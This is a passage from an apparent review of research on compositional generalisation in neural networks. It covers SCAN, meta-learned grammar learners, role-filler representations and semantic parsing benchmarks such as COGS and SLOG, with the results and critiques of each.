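Researchers soon built networks specifically for SCAN. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes one that processes word order separately from word meaning. The network averaged 91.0% on the add-jump split, but the standard deviation over 25 runs was 27.4 points, so some runs must have scored far below the average. It scored 15.2% on the length split.

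Another approach builds in the knowledge that the verbs are interchangeable, so that swapping "jump" and "walk" in a command must swap JUMP and WALK in the output. With this constraint, the network in *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) scored 100% on add-jump. It also scored 100% on a split in which "around" and "right" never occur together in training, but only 28.5% on length. Because the constraint was built in, the add-jump score does not show that a network can discover for itself that the verbs are interchangeable.

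*Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021) instead kept a transformer and trained it to predict two extra sequences alongside the actions, which produced perfect length generalisation. Without these extra sequences, two-layer transformers in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) still scored zero on add-jump under all four training schedules.

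### Changing the data

Patel and colleagues added new verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", that followed the same rules as "walk", without changing the architecture. They kept the training set no larger than the original, and "jump" still appeared only alone. With enough verbs, the accuracy of both transformers and recurrent networks on the unchanged add-jump test rose from near zero to nearly perfect. The vector for "jump" also moved closer to those of the other verbs. The new verbs had to appear in many longer commands, because models struggled when most of these verbs appeared in only one.

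In a further experiment, Patel and colleagues trained a transformer first on 50 verbs and then on the original SCAN data. It generalised very poorly when they let all its weights change in the second stage, but nearly perfectly when they froze everything except the input vectors and the output layer. The frozen part already contained a general mechanism for combining verbs with words like "twice", so "jump" only needed a vector that the mechanism could use. This is good evidence that the failure came from what the network learned from the original data rather than from a limit of the architecture.

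Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, measured what kind of variety matters. Every command in their version of SCAN had two halves. One of the eight verbs never appeared in the first half during training but always appeared there in the test. They then varied the mix of verbs in the second half and measured its entropy,

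H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

where p(v) is the proportion of second halves that contain verb v. If only one verb ever appears, H is 0. Four equally common verbs give 2 bits, and eight give the maximum of 3.

Recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers all generalised well at high entropy and poorly at 1 bit. Doubling the number of distinct training commands from 3,000 to 6,000 made little difference to the transformer, and larger models did no better. At 2 bits, the transformer scored close to 100% when the training data used all eight verbs in unequal proportions, but around 80% when it used only four verbs in equal proportions. Entropy alone therefore doesn't fully predict success. A network designed to treat verbs as interchangeable solved the task even at zero entropy, so the data contained enough information for a learner with the right assumptions.

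These results favour the coverage explanation, though the variety of examples matters more than their number. They also make a score of zero on add-jump weaker evidence about neural networks in general, because the original training set had only three other verbs from which a model could learn that verbs are interchangeable.

### Prompting and fine-tuning language models

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 models on SCAN without training them on it. Their method first has the model split a command into smaller ones. In an example from *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), "look around right thrice and walk twice" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". The model then translates these in order, with each answer added to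 the prompt for the next.

On the length split, the best model scored 99.7% with this method and 16.2% with ordinary chain of thought. Both prompts contained the same 14 worked translations, so the improvement came from breaking up the command. The model made only 13 errors with this method, misapplying "twice" or "thrice" after "around" in six and treating "after" as "and" in seven.

This success differs slightly from what Lake and Baroni were testing for. Zhou and colleagues chose their examples to cover the meaning of every SCAN command, and the model had already met words like "jump" and "twice" in ordinary text. It also wrote repetitions in shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2, which a script expanded, so it didn't have to write out long sequences. The experiment shows that a language model can apply the rules when the prompt supplies them and a procedure breaks up the problem, but not that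 it would find the rules and the procedure unaided.

Fine-tuning on SCAN has been less successful. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models scored 11.9% and 18.4% on the length split. On "turn left" the models scored 69.0% and 78.1%, below Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final outputs raised the length scores to at most 23.4% and 22.7%.

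Most of that gain came from choosing better among answers the model could already produce. With ten attempts per command, the fine-tuned Llama model found a correct answer for 23.8% of the length commands, and the best reinforcement-trained version for 24.4%. Pretraining on vast amounts of text evidently does not guarantee that a model will learn SCAN's rules from SCAN's training data.

Training on many artificial grammars, an approach related to meta-learning, can produce much better results. A system in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) scored 99.59% on SCAN after training only on randomly generated grammars.

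### Tensor products and role learning networks

Recurrent networks succeed on the random split, but their success doesn't show what their hidden states contain. The states may be what Smolensky called tensor product representations, which bind each word to its role.

Take "jump left", with the filler vectors (2, 1) for "jump" and (0, 3) for "left". Let the role vectors be (1, 0) for the first word and (0, 1) for the second. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role:

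- jump ⊗ first is a grid with rows (2, 0) and (1, 0).
- left ⊗ second is a grid with rows (0, 0) and (0, 3).

Their sum has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The reverse order, "left jump", gives rows (0, 2) and (3, 1), so the two can be told apart. Multiplying the first grid by the role vector (1, 0) recovers (2, 1), the vector for "jump".

Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, investigated whether an ordinary network had learned something equivalent. They trained a recurrent network on SCAN's random split, where it scored 98.47%. It had no attention, so everything the decoder knew about a command had to come from a single vector of 100 numbers. They then trained a second network, ROLE, to reproduce that vector with the formula

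e(S) ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where S is the command, f₁ and r₁ are the filler and role vectors for its first word, and so on. The matrix W and the constant vector b convert the sum into 100 numbers.

ROLE reads the command and assigns each word a weighted mixture of 50 role vectors, with a penalty that pushes each mixture towards a single role. Training minimises the mean squared difference between the formula's output and the encoder's vector by adjusting the fillers, the roles, the way ROLE assigns them, W and b. The original network doesn't change, and nothing in its own training explicitly favoured tensor products.

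ROLE's approximations could closely match the encoder's vectors and still miss information that the decoder uses. To test this, Soulos and colleagues gave the original decoder the approximations in place of the encoder's vectors. It produced the correct actions for 94.83% of commands. Approximations based on roles chosen by hand did much worse. The best of these identified each word by its neighbours and scored 44.00%, while numbering the words from left to right scored 6.68%.

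ROLE used only 16 of its 50 roles, and the researchers worked out 47 rules that predict its assignments for 98.7% of commands. For "jump opposite left", the rules assign role 46 to "jump", role 2 to "opposite" and role 26 to "left". For "jump around left", "jump" keeps role 46, but "around" gets role 3 and "left" gets role 22. The numbers are only labels. To turn the encoding of the first command into that of the second, one computes

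e′ = e − W(f_opposite ⊗ r₂ + f_left ⊗ r₂₆) + W(f_around ⊗ r₃ + f_left ⊗ r₂₂).

If the formula is right, the decoder should produce LTURN JUMP four times instead of LTURN LTURN JUMP, even though the encoder never received the word "around". Edits of this kind produced the predicted output with high accuracy, even when the researchers made several in a row.

This is much stronger evidence of systematic representations than a probe could provide, and it comes from a network that had only passed an in-distribution test. It doesn't explain the failure on add-jump, because this network had seen "jump" in many longer commands.

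Soulos and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the roles may cause such failures. For instance, the first word following "after" can take role 4, 10 or 17 depending on the words that come later. They propose that generalising outside the training distribution requires a simpler scheme, but they did not compare this network with one that fails. The method needed a single vector for the whole command, so they did not apply it to transformers. McCoy and colleagues' later substitutions in language models suggest that the basic idea extends beyond recurrent networks.

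### Homomorphism error

ROLE describes one trained network in detail. In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du (2026) wanted a single score that would predict how well a network generalises. Researchers who predict SCAN errors from the geometry of hidden states share this aim. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves an operation, so combining two things and then mapping the result is the same as mapping each and then combining them. If a network encoded "jump twice" this way, its states for "jump" and "twice" would be enough to compute its state for the phrase.

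Let Φ(e) be the network's state for an expression e at some layer. Homomorphism error is the average squared difference

HE = average of ‖Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂) − Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂)‖²,

where e₁ ∘ e₂ is the combined expression and ⋆ is an operation that the researchers train to predict its state. Suppose the states for "jump" and "twice" are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and ⋆ has learned to add them. The prediction is (1, 2), so if the actual state for "jump twice" is (1, 1.5), the error is 0.5² = 0.25. An and Du used three kinds of operation and averaged the results. They calculated one score for modifiers such as "twice" and another for connecting words such as "then".

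The experiments used small transformers trained from scratch on SCAN-like commands with up to two verbs and tested on commands with 5 to 12 verbs. In one experiment, nonsense words were inserted into the training commands. As the number of these words rose from 0 to 15, average accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%, and modifier error rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. In a curve fitted to these results, modifier error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.73). But accuracy varied by only about five percentage points, and all of that variation came from one kind of disruption. Increasing the depth from 1 to 10 layers had almost no effect on either measure.

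An and Du then added modifier error to the training loss. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, this lowered modifier error (p = 0.00011) and raised out-of-distribution accuracy (p = 0.023). They interpret this as evidence that more compositional states cause better generalisation.

This interpretation is doubtful because they define the state of "jump twice" as the average of the vectors at "jump" and "twice", ½(h_jump + h_twice). In the training penalty, ⋆ receives those two vectors and has to predict their average. Plain averaging would do this with zero error in any network, including one that had memorised every command. The penalty can also fall just because the vectors get smaller. The improvement in accuracy may be real, but the penalty could have produced it without making the states more compositional. A better test would compare the parts with a state that the network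 computes for the whole phrase.

### TranSGrid and what SCAN leaves out

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) make a similar criticism. A SCAN command specifies which actions to perform and in what order, so a network never has to work out how to reach a goal. The actions also don't interact, so JUMP is the right translation of "jump" whatever comes before it. Many studies also focus on testing productivity, the ability to handle longer sequences.

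Their alternative, TranSGrid, presents two 6 × 6 grids of digits. The model has to find a sequence of actions that turns the first grid into the second. It can shift a row or column, swap neighbouring rows or columns, or rotate a 2 × 2 block. Because these actions affect overlapping cells, a later one can partly undo an earlier one. Many test items contain routines of three to five actions that largely cancel out, changing only a few cells. Any sequence that produces the target counts as correct.

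Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers from scratch on 30 million examples with reference solutions of one to nine actions. The largest model solved 79.6% of ordinary held-out items, 55.3% of TranSGrid and 15.8% of TranSGrid's hardest part. The 15.8% figure exaggerates the effect of interactions, because about three quarters of the hardest items have reference solutions longer than any in training. The middle group is a fairer test, because its solutions of five to eight actions are within the training range. The largest model solved only 54.3% of this group, so length alone cannot explain the difficulty.

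The researchers then restored SCAN's simplifications. When actions affected separate parts of the grid, the largest model's overall score rose from 55.3% to 78.4%, almost the same as on ordinary held-out items. When the researchers supplied every action except the last, the score rose only to 65.3%. It came close to the score on ordinary items only when an item counted as correct if any of eight candidate answers was right. The evidence that interactions between actions matter is therefore stronger than the evidence that having to find the actions matters. The second comparison is also harder to interpret, because supplying most of the answer leaves fewer opportunities for mistakes.

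The criticism limits what a high score on SCAN can show, but it casts less doubt on a low one. A network that cannot carry out "jump twice" has failed to recombine two familiar parts, even if the task involves no planning. A low score on TranSGrid is harder to interpret, because a model may have learned how the actions combine and still fail to search effectively for a solution. The largest model tested on it had only 88 million parameters, and none of the seven had any language pretraining, so the scores don't indicate how well current large language models would do.

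## Networks trained to learn new grammars from examples

Most ordinary networks trained on SCAN failed to use a verb correctly in longer commands if they had seen it only by itself. Six years after introducing that test, Lake and Baroni reported a transformer that could use such a word correctly in languages not included in its training. Their paper, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), presented the result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

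Lake and Baroni's method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning. Each problem, called an episode, has its own invented grammar, with four words that name colours and three function words that repeat or rearrange the colours of their neighbours. The network receives 14 study examples and a query in a single input, and has to output the colours that the query stands for. A word can mean "red" in one episode and "repeat three times" in the next, so memorising meanings doesn't help. Lake and Baroni trained a network of about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 episodes and then froze its weights, so it could learn about a new grammar only from the examples in its input.

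### A worked episode

The table shows nine of the 14 study examples from one version of the grammar in Lake and Baroni's main test.

| Words | Colours |
|---|---|
| dax | yellow |
| fep | red |
| blicket | pink |
| gazzer | green |
| blicket wif | pink pink pink |
| fep zup dax | red yellow red |
| blicket kiki fep | red pink |
| blicket wif kiki fep | red pink pink pink |
| blicket kiki fep wif | red red red pink |

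"Wif" triples the word before it. "Zup" puts the colour on its left both before and after the colour on its right, and "kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it. The last two rows show that "wif" applies before "kiki". "Gazzer" appears only alone, which makes it the equivalent of "jump" in SCAN.

One query was "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". "Gazzer zup fep" gives green red green, and "dax wif" gives yellow yellow yellow. "Kiki" swaps the order of the two parts, so the answer is yellow yellow yellow green red green. This answer has six colours, and no study example has more than four.

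### The comparison with people

Lake and Baroni taught the same grammar to 25 people, with the words and colours reshuffled for each person. The participants gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any they had studied. The best of ten trained networks answered every query correctly when it gave its most probable output, and the average network scored 92.9%. An ordinary transformer trained only on the 14 examples answered no query correctly in any of ten runs.

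When Lake and Baroni sampled from the best network's output probabilities, it was right 82.4% of the time, close to the human figure. This match was largely due to how they trained it. In a fifth of the training queries, they replaced the correct answer with a human-like error, such as giving one colour for every word, and they chose that proportion to match people's accuracy. The network's difficulties also correlated with people's (r = 0.79), which is more interesting, but ten queries is a very small sample.

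The method also raised accuracy on SCAN's add-jump split to 99.8%. In training, the researchers kept shuffling the meanings of the verbs and directions, which taught the network that these words are interchangeable. The network still scored 0% on the length split. Lake and Baroni accept this limit and expect success only when a new episode is in-distribution relative to the training episodes, even if the query is unlike the study examples. Within that limit, the network could learn rules it had not seen in training, and it scored 99.3% on 26 of them that each produced eight colours.

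### Changes of word, colour and rule

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a released version of the network that had not been trained on the human-like errors. They kept Lake and Baroni's study examples, generated 100 random queries and tried each query with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 of the queries correctly under every assignment, and 25 were not answered correctly under any.

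The network sometimes failed when a query it could handle was changed by one word. It could handle queries of the form "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which was in the original test. If the first word changes to "blicket", the answer should be green green green pink green pink. The network answered 1,993 of 4,320 versions of this altered query correctly, or 46%. In another 1,045 it followed a different bracketing, which the study examples do not support, and in the remaining 1,282 its answer fitted no reading. Shuffling the study examples raised accuracy to 64%, although the rules do not depend on their order.

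The network's accuracy also varied with the choice of colour, which should not matter. It got the altered query right 62% of the time when the word that had appeared only on its own meant green, but 16% of the time when it meant yellow. With shuffled examples, accuracy ranged from 76% for red to 41% for yellow. These differences are hard to reconcile with the network having learned rules that apply to any word.

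Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the grammar by replacing "repeat three times" with "repeat *n* times". The network could learn the rule for values of *n* from 2 to 8, the range it was trained on, though its accuracy fell as *n* rose. It could not learn to repeat something once or nine times. When they trained a new network without any rules of length 4, it could not reliably learn "repeat four times", even though it was trained on shorter and longer rules. The gap in the training data explains this well, but it is a weaker explanation for why another network, trained on all lengths from 2 to 8 equally often, struggled to generalise at all.

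### Longer inputs and chains of rules

Lake and Baroni's own caveat predicts the failure to learn "repeat nine times". Failures inside the range of the training would be a stronger objection. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, by Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, tests for these using a separately trained copy of the transformer, which scored 95.2% on the standard held-out episodes.

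The test grammars behind that score are less novel than they seem. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, had already found that 179 of the 200 held-out grammars reuse a combination of function rules from training, with only the words and colours changed. Willkomm and colleagues, who counted slightly differently, found only one grammar that contains a form of rule absent from training.

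Accuracy in some episodes was also far below the average. In the worst one, Woydt and colleagues found that the network was 41% accurate, partly because it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "three times". The only example with the word for "twice" applied it to an already tripled colour and gave six colours, so simple arithmetic was enough to work out its meaning.

Willkomm and colleagues then varied one feature at a time. As the input grew from two words to eight, the maximum length in training, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%. The network could still reproduce at least 99% of the study examples, so it had not lost access to them. Long inputs were less common in training, which probably explains part of the fall, but accuracy also varied among inputs of the same length. On seven-word inputs with a rule that swaps its two sides, the network scored 74–78% when one side was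 a single word and 36–51% when both sides had more than one word.

The network scored 0% on rules that return their argument unchanged, where if "dax" means yellow, "dax" followed by the function word also means yellow. Every function in training had produced at least two colours. The network made the opposite error with colour words, which had always stood for one colour. In some episodes the examples together implied that "dax" meant blue yellow. The network reproduced all the examples but answered the query "dax" with a single colour. By contrast, it scored 95% on unseen pairings of familiar argument types and output patterns. Lake and Baroni's caveat covers the failures with new rule forms, but the contrast suggests that the network fits new words into familiar patterns rather than working out rules.

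Their most damaging test used two rules, f, which swaps what is on either side of it, and g, which keeps the order. Suppose a, b, c and d each name a colour and the grammar applies g before f. Then "a f b g c f d" should give the colours of d, b, c and a, because b and c stay in order while everything around them swaps. The network got none of these queries right. Most of its answers followed the order d, c, b, a, which is what three uses of f would give. When the researchers asked separately for the inner part, "b g c", and for the outer part with the correct inner result filled in, the network got both right 98.8% of the time. The examples had shown f and g together in both orders, and the lengths and rule forms were within the training range. Another released network, trained without the human-like errors, failed in the same way.

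### Three levels of evidence

Willkomm and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence for compositional ability:

1. Benchmark evidence is accuracy on held-out episodes generated in the same way as the training episodes.
2. Behavioural evidence shows whether the network keeps applying a rule when the length, the form of the rule or the way rules combine changes.
3. Grammar-level evidence requires recovering an explicit grammar from the network's internal states and showing that this grammar accounts for its outputs.

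They use only behavioural evidence because the failures they found are enough to reject the claim that this training produces systematic behaviour, whatever the network's internal representations are like. If the network had succeeded, its behaviour alone would not have shown whether its internal representations were systematic.

This is a reasonable argument about the training method, but it doesn't explain why the chain of f and g fails. The network may have had too little practice with chains or too few layers, or an intermediate result may never have reached the output. Willkomm and colleagues found that adding layers did not consistently improve benchmark accuracy. But the benchmark queries come from the same process as the training queries, about three quarters of which apply at most one function, so this result is weak evidence about chains.

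### A circuit for applying one rule

In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) traced how a smaller transformer, with two encoder layers and two decoder layers, solves a simpler version of the task in which every query applies a single function. They published a fuller analysis as *Circuit explained* (2026), in which the network solved 94% of held-out episodes.

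Suppose A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and an example shows that "B S D" gives pink blue pink. The query is "A S B". Some attention heads link each colour in the example to the word that names it. This recodes pink blue pink as third, first, third, because D is the third word in "B S D" and B is the first. Other heads label red as first and blue as third, the positions of A and B in the query. The decoder then reads the recoded pattern one entry at a time and picks the colour with the matching position, which produces blue red blue.

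To test this account, Tang and colleagues swapped the position information for A and B at an early head. As they predicted, the main output head's attention moved from red to blue, while a random shuffle produced no such shift. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Other heads do the same job, which limited the drop and prevented the researchers from fully controlling the output. They found a similar circuit in a second network with more layers and a wider range of functions.

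The positions act as roles and the colours as fillers, so this network has a narrow kind of role–filler binding. But linear probes could not identify which function S represented from any of the hidden states tested. The network apparently uses the example as a template and never forms a separate encoding of what S does, although a linear probe could miss a nonlinear one. The circuit is also inflexible, since moving the function word from the middle to the front, as in "S A B", reduced performance to chance.

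A template mechanism would explain much of what the critics found in the larger network. It can put new words into a demonstrated pattern, which may be why the network had so little trouble with new rules that had eight-colour outputs, but it has no obvious way to pass the result of one rule to another. But nobody has shown that the larger network uses the same circuit, and Tang and colleagues expect queries with several functions to need a more complex one.

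### What recovering a grammar would require

Recovering a grammar from a network's internal states would take much more than explaining how the network applies one function. For the episode with "gazzer", researchers would have to find the four colour meanings, the three function rules, what each function can take as an argument and which function applies first. The recovered grammar would also have to predict the network's answers to new queries, including its mistakes. A demanding causal test would change the encoding of "wif" from "three times" to "twice" and check that the answers to all queries containing "wif" change accordingly, while other answers stay the same.

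Soulos and colleagues came fairly close to this with their role learning network, but they applied it to a recurrent network that had learned a single fixed language, whereas here the grammar changes with every input. There may also be no grammar to find. A network that reproduces examples implying that "dax" means two colours, then gives one colour for "dax", is not following a single grammar for that episode. It may use the examples afresh for each query.

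### The case for the defence

Lake and Baroni argue that people are not perfectly systematic either, so networks should be judged against human performance. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* gives some further support for the comparison. It describes networks that, after meta-learning, could combine rules in unseen tasks. They also did better when related trials came in blocks than when they were mixed, as people do.

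Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that human slips can come from distraction or limited memory even when the underlying ability is systematic, and that the original experiment gave people only a few complex queries. They think people who had practised repeating things three and five times could probably learn "repeat four times". This seems likely, but neither critique tested people on the queries that the networks failed. Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore do not refute the claim that the network errs where people do.

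Researchers also disagree about whether systematicity has to be guaranteed. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically, so a single success does not contradict them. Woydt and colleagues think that a training method that reliably produced systematic networks would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn.

Lake and Baroni claim to have answered the original challenge, so it is fair to expect the network to be reliable, though not to guarantee a correct answer to every query, since people don't meet that standard. The test with f and g requires little more than reliability, because the examples demonstrate both rules, the network can do both parts, and the query is no longer than those in training.

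The remaining defence is that the networks need broader practice. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, argue that conventional training neither rewards systematic generalisation nor gives networks enough practice at it. They think the varied text used to train large language models partly supplies both the incentive and the practice. Goodale and Mascarenhas object that GPT-4 scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task. That result is from 2023, and the score fell to 14% when the examples came in random order, so it is weak evidence of what broad training can achieve now.

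Willkomm and colleagues expect that practising chains of f and g would add one more familiar pattern without teaching the network to derive new ones. They cite a visual reasoning task in which removing two-step combinations from training cut accuracy on three-step combinations from 87% to 21%. The drop shows how much practice matters, but also that practice on two steps can help with three. Training on a wider range of grammars and then repeating the f and g test would show whether the failure disappears or occurs with other combinations instead.

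## Who did what to whom: turning sentences into logical forms

SCAN's commands and the invented colour grammars leave out most of what an English sentence expresses, including who did what to whom. Semantic parsing tests this directly. A network receives a sentence and has to produce its logical form, a formula that states the meaning. In an example from Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

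\*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄).

Each number is a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, so x₂ is the eating. Its agent is x₁, the hedgehog, and its theme, the thing acted on, is x₄, the cake. The asterisk marks "the" rather than "a". The correct formula requires role–filler binding, because swapping x₁ and x₄ in the last two terms would change the meaning to the cake eating the hedgehog.

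### Familiar words and unfamiliar structures

COGS has 24,155 training examples and 21 generalisation tests of 1,000 sentences each. Eighteen tests are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog." The other three tests are structural. One uses phrases like "the cake on the plate" as subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned," although they occur in training only as objects. The other two nest phrases 3 to 12 levels deep, after training on at most two levels.

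Kim and Linzen trained small transformers and recurrent networks from scratch. The networks scored 96–99% on ordinary held-out sentences but only 16–35% on the generalisation tests, and at or near zero on the structural ones. Making the transformer five times larger did not help. Giving the networks 100 examples of each key word instead of one raised scores on the lexical tests, but this doesn't apply to the structural ones.

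Later work widened the gap between lexical and structural performance. Better training settings raised a transformer's overall score from 35% to 81%, but it scored 0% on the structural tests. Bruns (2025) points out in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* that Lake and Baroni's meta-learned network also scored 0% on the structural tests, despite scoring above 99% on the lexical ones.

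### Failures that came from the notation

COGS marks an answer wrong unless it matches the expected formula exactly, including the variable numbers. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) suspected that this made the networks look worse than they were. They first deleted the redundant "x" and underscore in front of each number. This raised a transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on a test in which names seen only in isolation appear as objects.

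Deep nesting also makes sentences longer, and the logical forms of longer sentences need variable numbers that never occur in training. Kim and Linzen had found that 90.3% of the errors on the nesting tests came from ending the output too early. Wu and colleagues joined existing training sentences, which added length but no deeper nesting, and their networks then outscored the best published results on both nesting tests. Length therefore caused most of the original failure on nesting.

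Scores on the test with modified subjects were harder to raise. In training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" come late in the sentence and so always have high numbers. When Wu and colleagues moved some of these phrases to the front, leaving them as objects, the transformer's score rose from 0% to 18.6%. Another change raised it to 82.7%. They added phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship" to the training data, as both subjects and objects, and wrote them with the same symbol as prepositional phrases. They present this as removing an artefact of the notation, but it also shows the network modified subjects, so it supports the coverage explanation at least as well. When the new phrases had their own symbol, the score was only 24.7%.

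ReCOGS, a revised version of the COGS benchmark, accepts any formula with the right meaning and numbers the variables at random. On sentences with modified subjects, recurrent networks averaged 13.4% and transformers 4.5%. The original notation explains why the earlier scores were exactly zero, but not why scores on ReCOGS are still so low.

Wu and colleagues concede that a learner could reasonably conclude from COGS that prepositional phrases only modify objects. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, consider the test reasonable and attribute the failures to training data with many words but few structures. They measure type diversity, the number of ways the training grammar can build a given kind of phrase. Adding new ways of building noun phrases improved performance on modified subjects, and diversity helped about as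 much with new structures as with new words. This agrees with Wold and colleagues' finding on SCAN that variety matters more than the number of examples. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) adds that the COGS training data already justify some of the combinations that models get wrong, if one specifies in advance which structures count as interchangeable.

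### SLOG's harder structures

*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extended COGS to 17 structural tests, including questions and relative clauses such as "the dog that Max held". Its scoring ignores variable names and the order of the terms. T5, a transformer pretrained on ordinary text, scored 40.6%, the first LLaMA model 40.1% and a transformer trained from scratch 27.1%. AM-Parser, which combines a neural network with explicit rules for assembling meanings, scored 70.8%.

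To separate depth from length, SLOG trains models on sentences with up to two levels of nesting and with four, then tests them on sentences with three. One test uses clauses nested inside clauses, as in "Ann read the book that the shop that the man that Sue met owned sold." T5 scored 64.1% on this test and the transformer trained from scratch scored zero, although both had trained on deeper sentences. On sentences with five or more levels, no transformer gave a correct answer longer than the longest answer in training. Length does not explain every failure, because T5 scored only 37.0% on nested prepositional phrases at these depths even when the correct answer was within that length.

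The results for modified phrases show a more specific weakness. Every model had seen such phrases on their own and as direct objects. The table gives the models' percentage accuracy when the phrases appear in other positions.

| Example | Trained from scratch | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fish was given to a cat on the mat. | 95.5 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 93.6 |
| Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat. | 22.9 | 50.5 | 75.5 | 100.0 |
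| Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish. | 4.5 | 9.7 | 36.3 | 77.9 |
| A cat on a mat ate a fish. | 0.0 | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 |

In the last two sentences, "the mat" comes between the verb and one of its arguments. Given "A cat on the mat froze", the transformers often produced a logical form in which the mat froze. They seem to have learned to link verbs to nearby nouns, which works for nearly all the training data.

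*On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) reports the best recent SLOG result, 90.7%. A pretrained network labels each word with a grammatical type that specifies what the word combines with and on which side, and fixed rules then assemble the sentence. These rules supply much of the systematicity that SLOG is meant to test. An earlier version, described in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026), had to learn the rules and scored 67.3%. When Wei sorted two of the tests with partial scores by grammatical pattern, each pattern was either entirely right or entirely wrong. Wei attributes the failures to patterns missing from the training data. This explanation fits the failures on modified subjects. For questions, it assumes that SLOG's training set contains none, but Li and colleagues describe the set as including questions like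 "What did Emma see?"

Wei's comparison uses the 2023 scores for T5 and LLaMA, which are weak evidence about current language models. Moisio and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which pretrained models handled modified subjects in COGS without difficulty. Such subjects are common in ordinary text, so the combination may not have been new to these models. But T5, also pretrained on ordinary text, scored only 0.8% on them in SLOG. So a model may still translate a structure incorrectly into a new notation even if the structure is common in its English training text.

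### Solving the task without sentence structure

Bruns shows that a transformer could in principle do almost all of this task. He wrote a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and tested it on a version of ReCOGS that keeps the original numbering. The program matches each sentence against 19 flat templates, without building a tree of phrases within phrases. It scored 92.2% on modified subjects and 100% on every other test. A high score on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a network represents sentences as trees.

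The program needed a rule to ignore nouns that follow a preposition when looking for an agent or theme. Without it, the program would interpret "The cake on the table burned" as meaning that the table burned. Bruns predicted that trained transformers lack such a rule, and this accounted for 96% of one category of their errors. The trained transformers averaged 19.7% on sentences with modified subjects, so the architecture can express a much better solution than training produces.

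Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, looked inside trained networks for a better solution. They cite earlier work by Yao and Koller, who used probes to argue that the encoder of such a network contains the necessary grammatical information but the decoder does not use it.

Kumon and Yanaka trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks, semantic parsing and translation from English to Japanese. Prepositional phrases modified only direct objects in training, but modified indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects in the tests. The researchers then searched each trained network for a subnetwork that did better, by learning which weights to set to zero while leaving the others unchanged.

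| Task and test | Whole network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing, indirect objects | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Parsing, subjects | 0.1% | 12.4% |
| Translation, indirect objects | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Translation, subjects | 0.0% | 57.0% |

The improvement suggests that the network contained a better mechanism but other parts of the network interfered with it. However, Kumon and Yanaka used some of the generalisation examples to choose which weights to remove, and tested the subnetwork on the others. They cite evidence that this kind of search teaches a network little, but the subnetwork's score still doesn't measure how well the network could do without seeing the new structure.

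Kumon and Yanaka erased grammatical information from the hidden states to find out what the subnetworks relied on. They used LEACE, which changes the states at each layer as little as possible while ensuring that no linear probe can recover a chosen property. Accuracy fell to almost zero when they erased all information about where phrases begin and end. It fell much less when they erased only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects, even though these were the phrases under test. They conclude that the subnetwork solves part of the task non-compositionally.

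This conclusion is plausible but not certain, because the narrower erasure leaves other grammatical information in place that the subnetwork might have used. For subjects, the same kind of erasure removed nearly all of the subnetwork's successes, so the subnetwork did seem to use the relevant structure when it answered correctly. Erasing information about modified direct objects raised accuracy on subjects considerably, especially in parsing, because what the network had learned about the familiar position was interfering with the new one.

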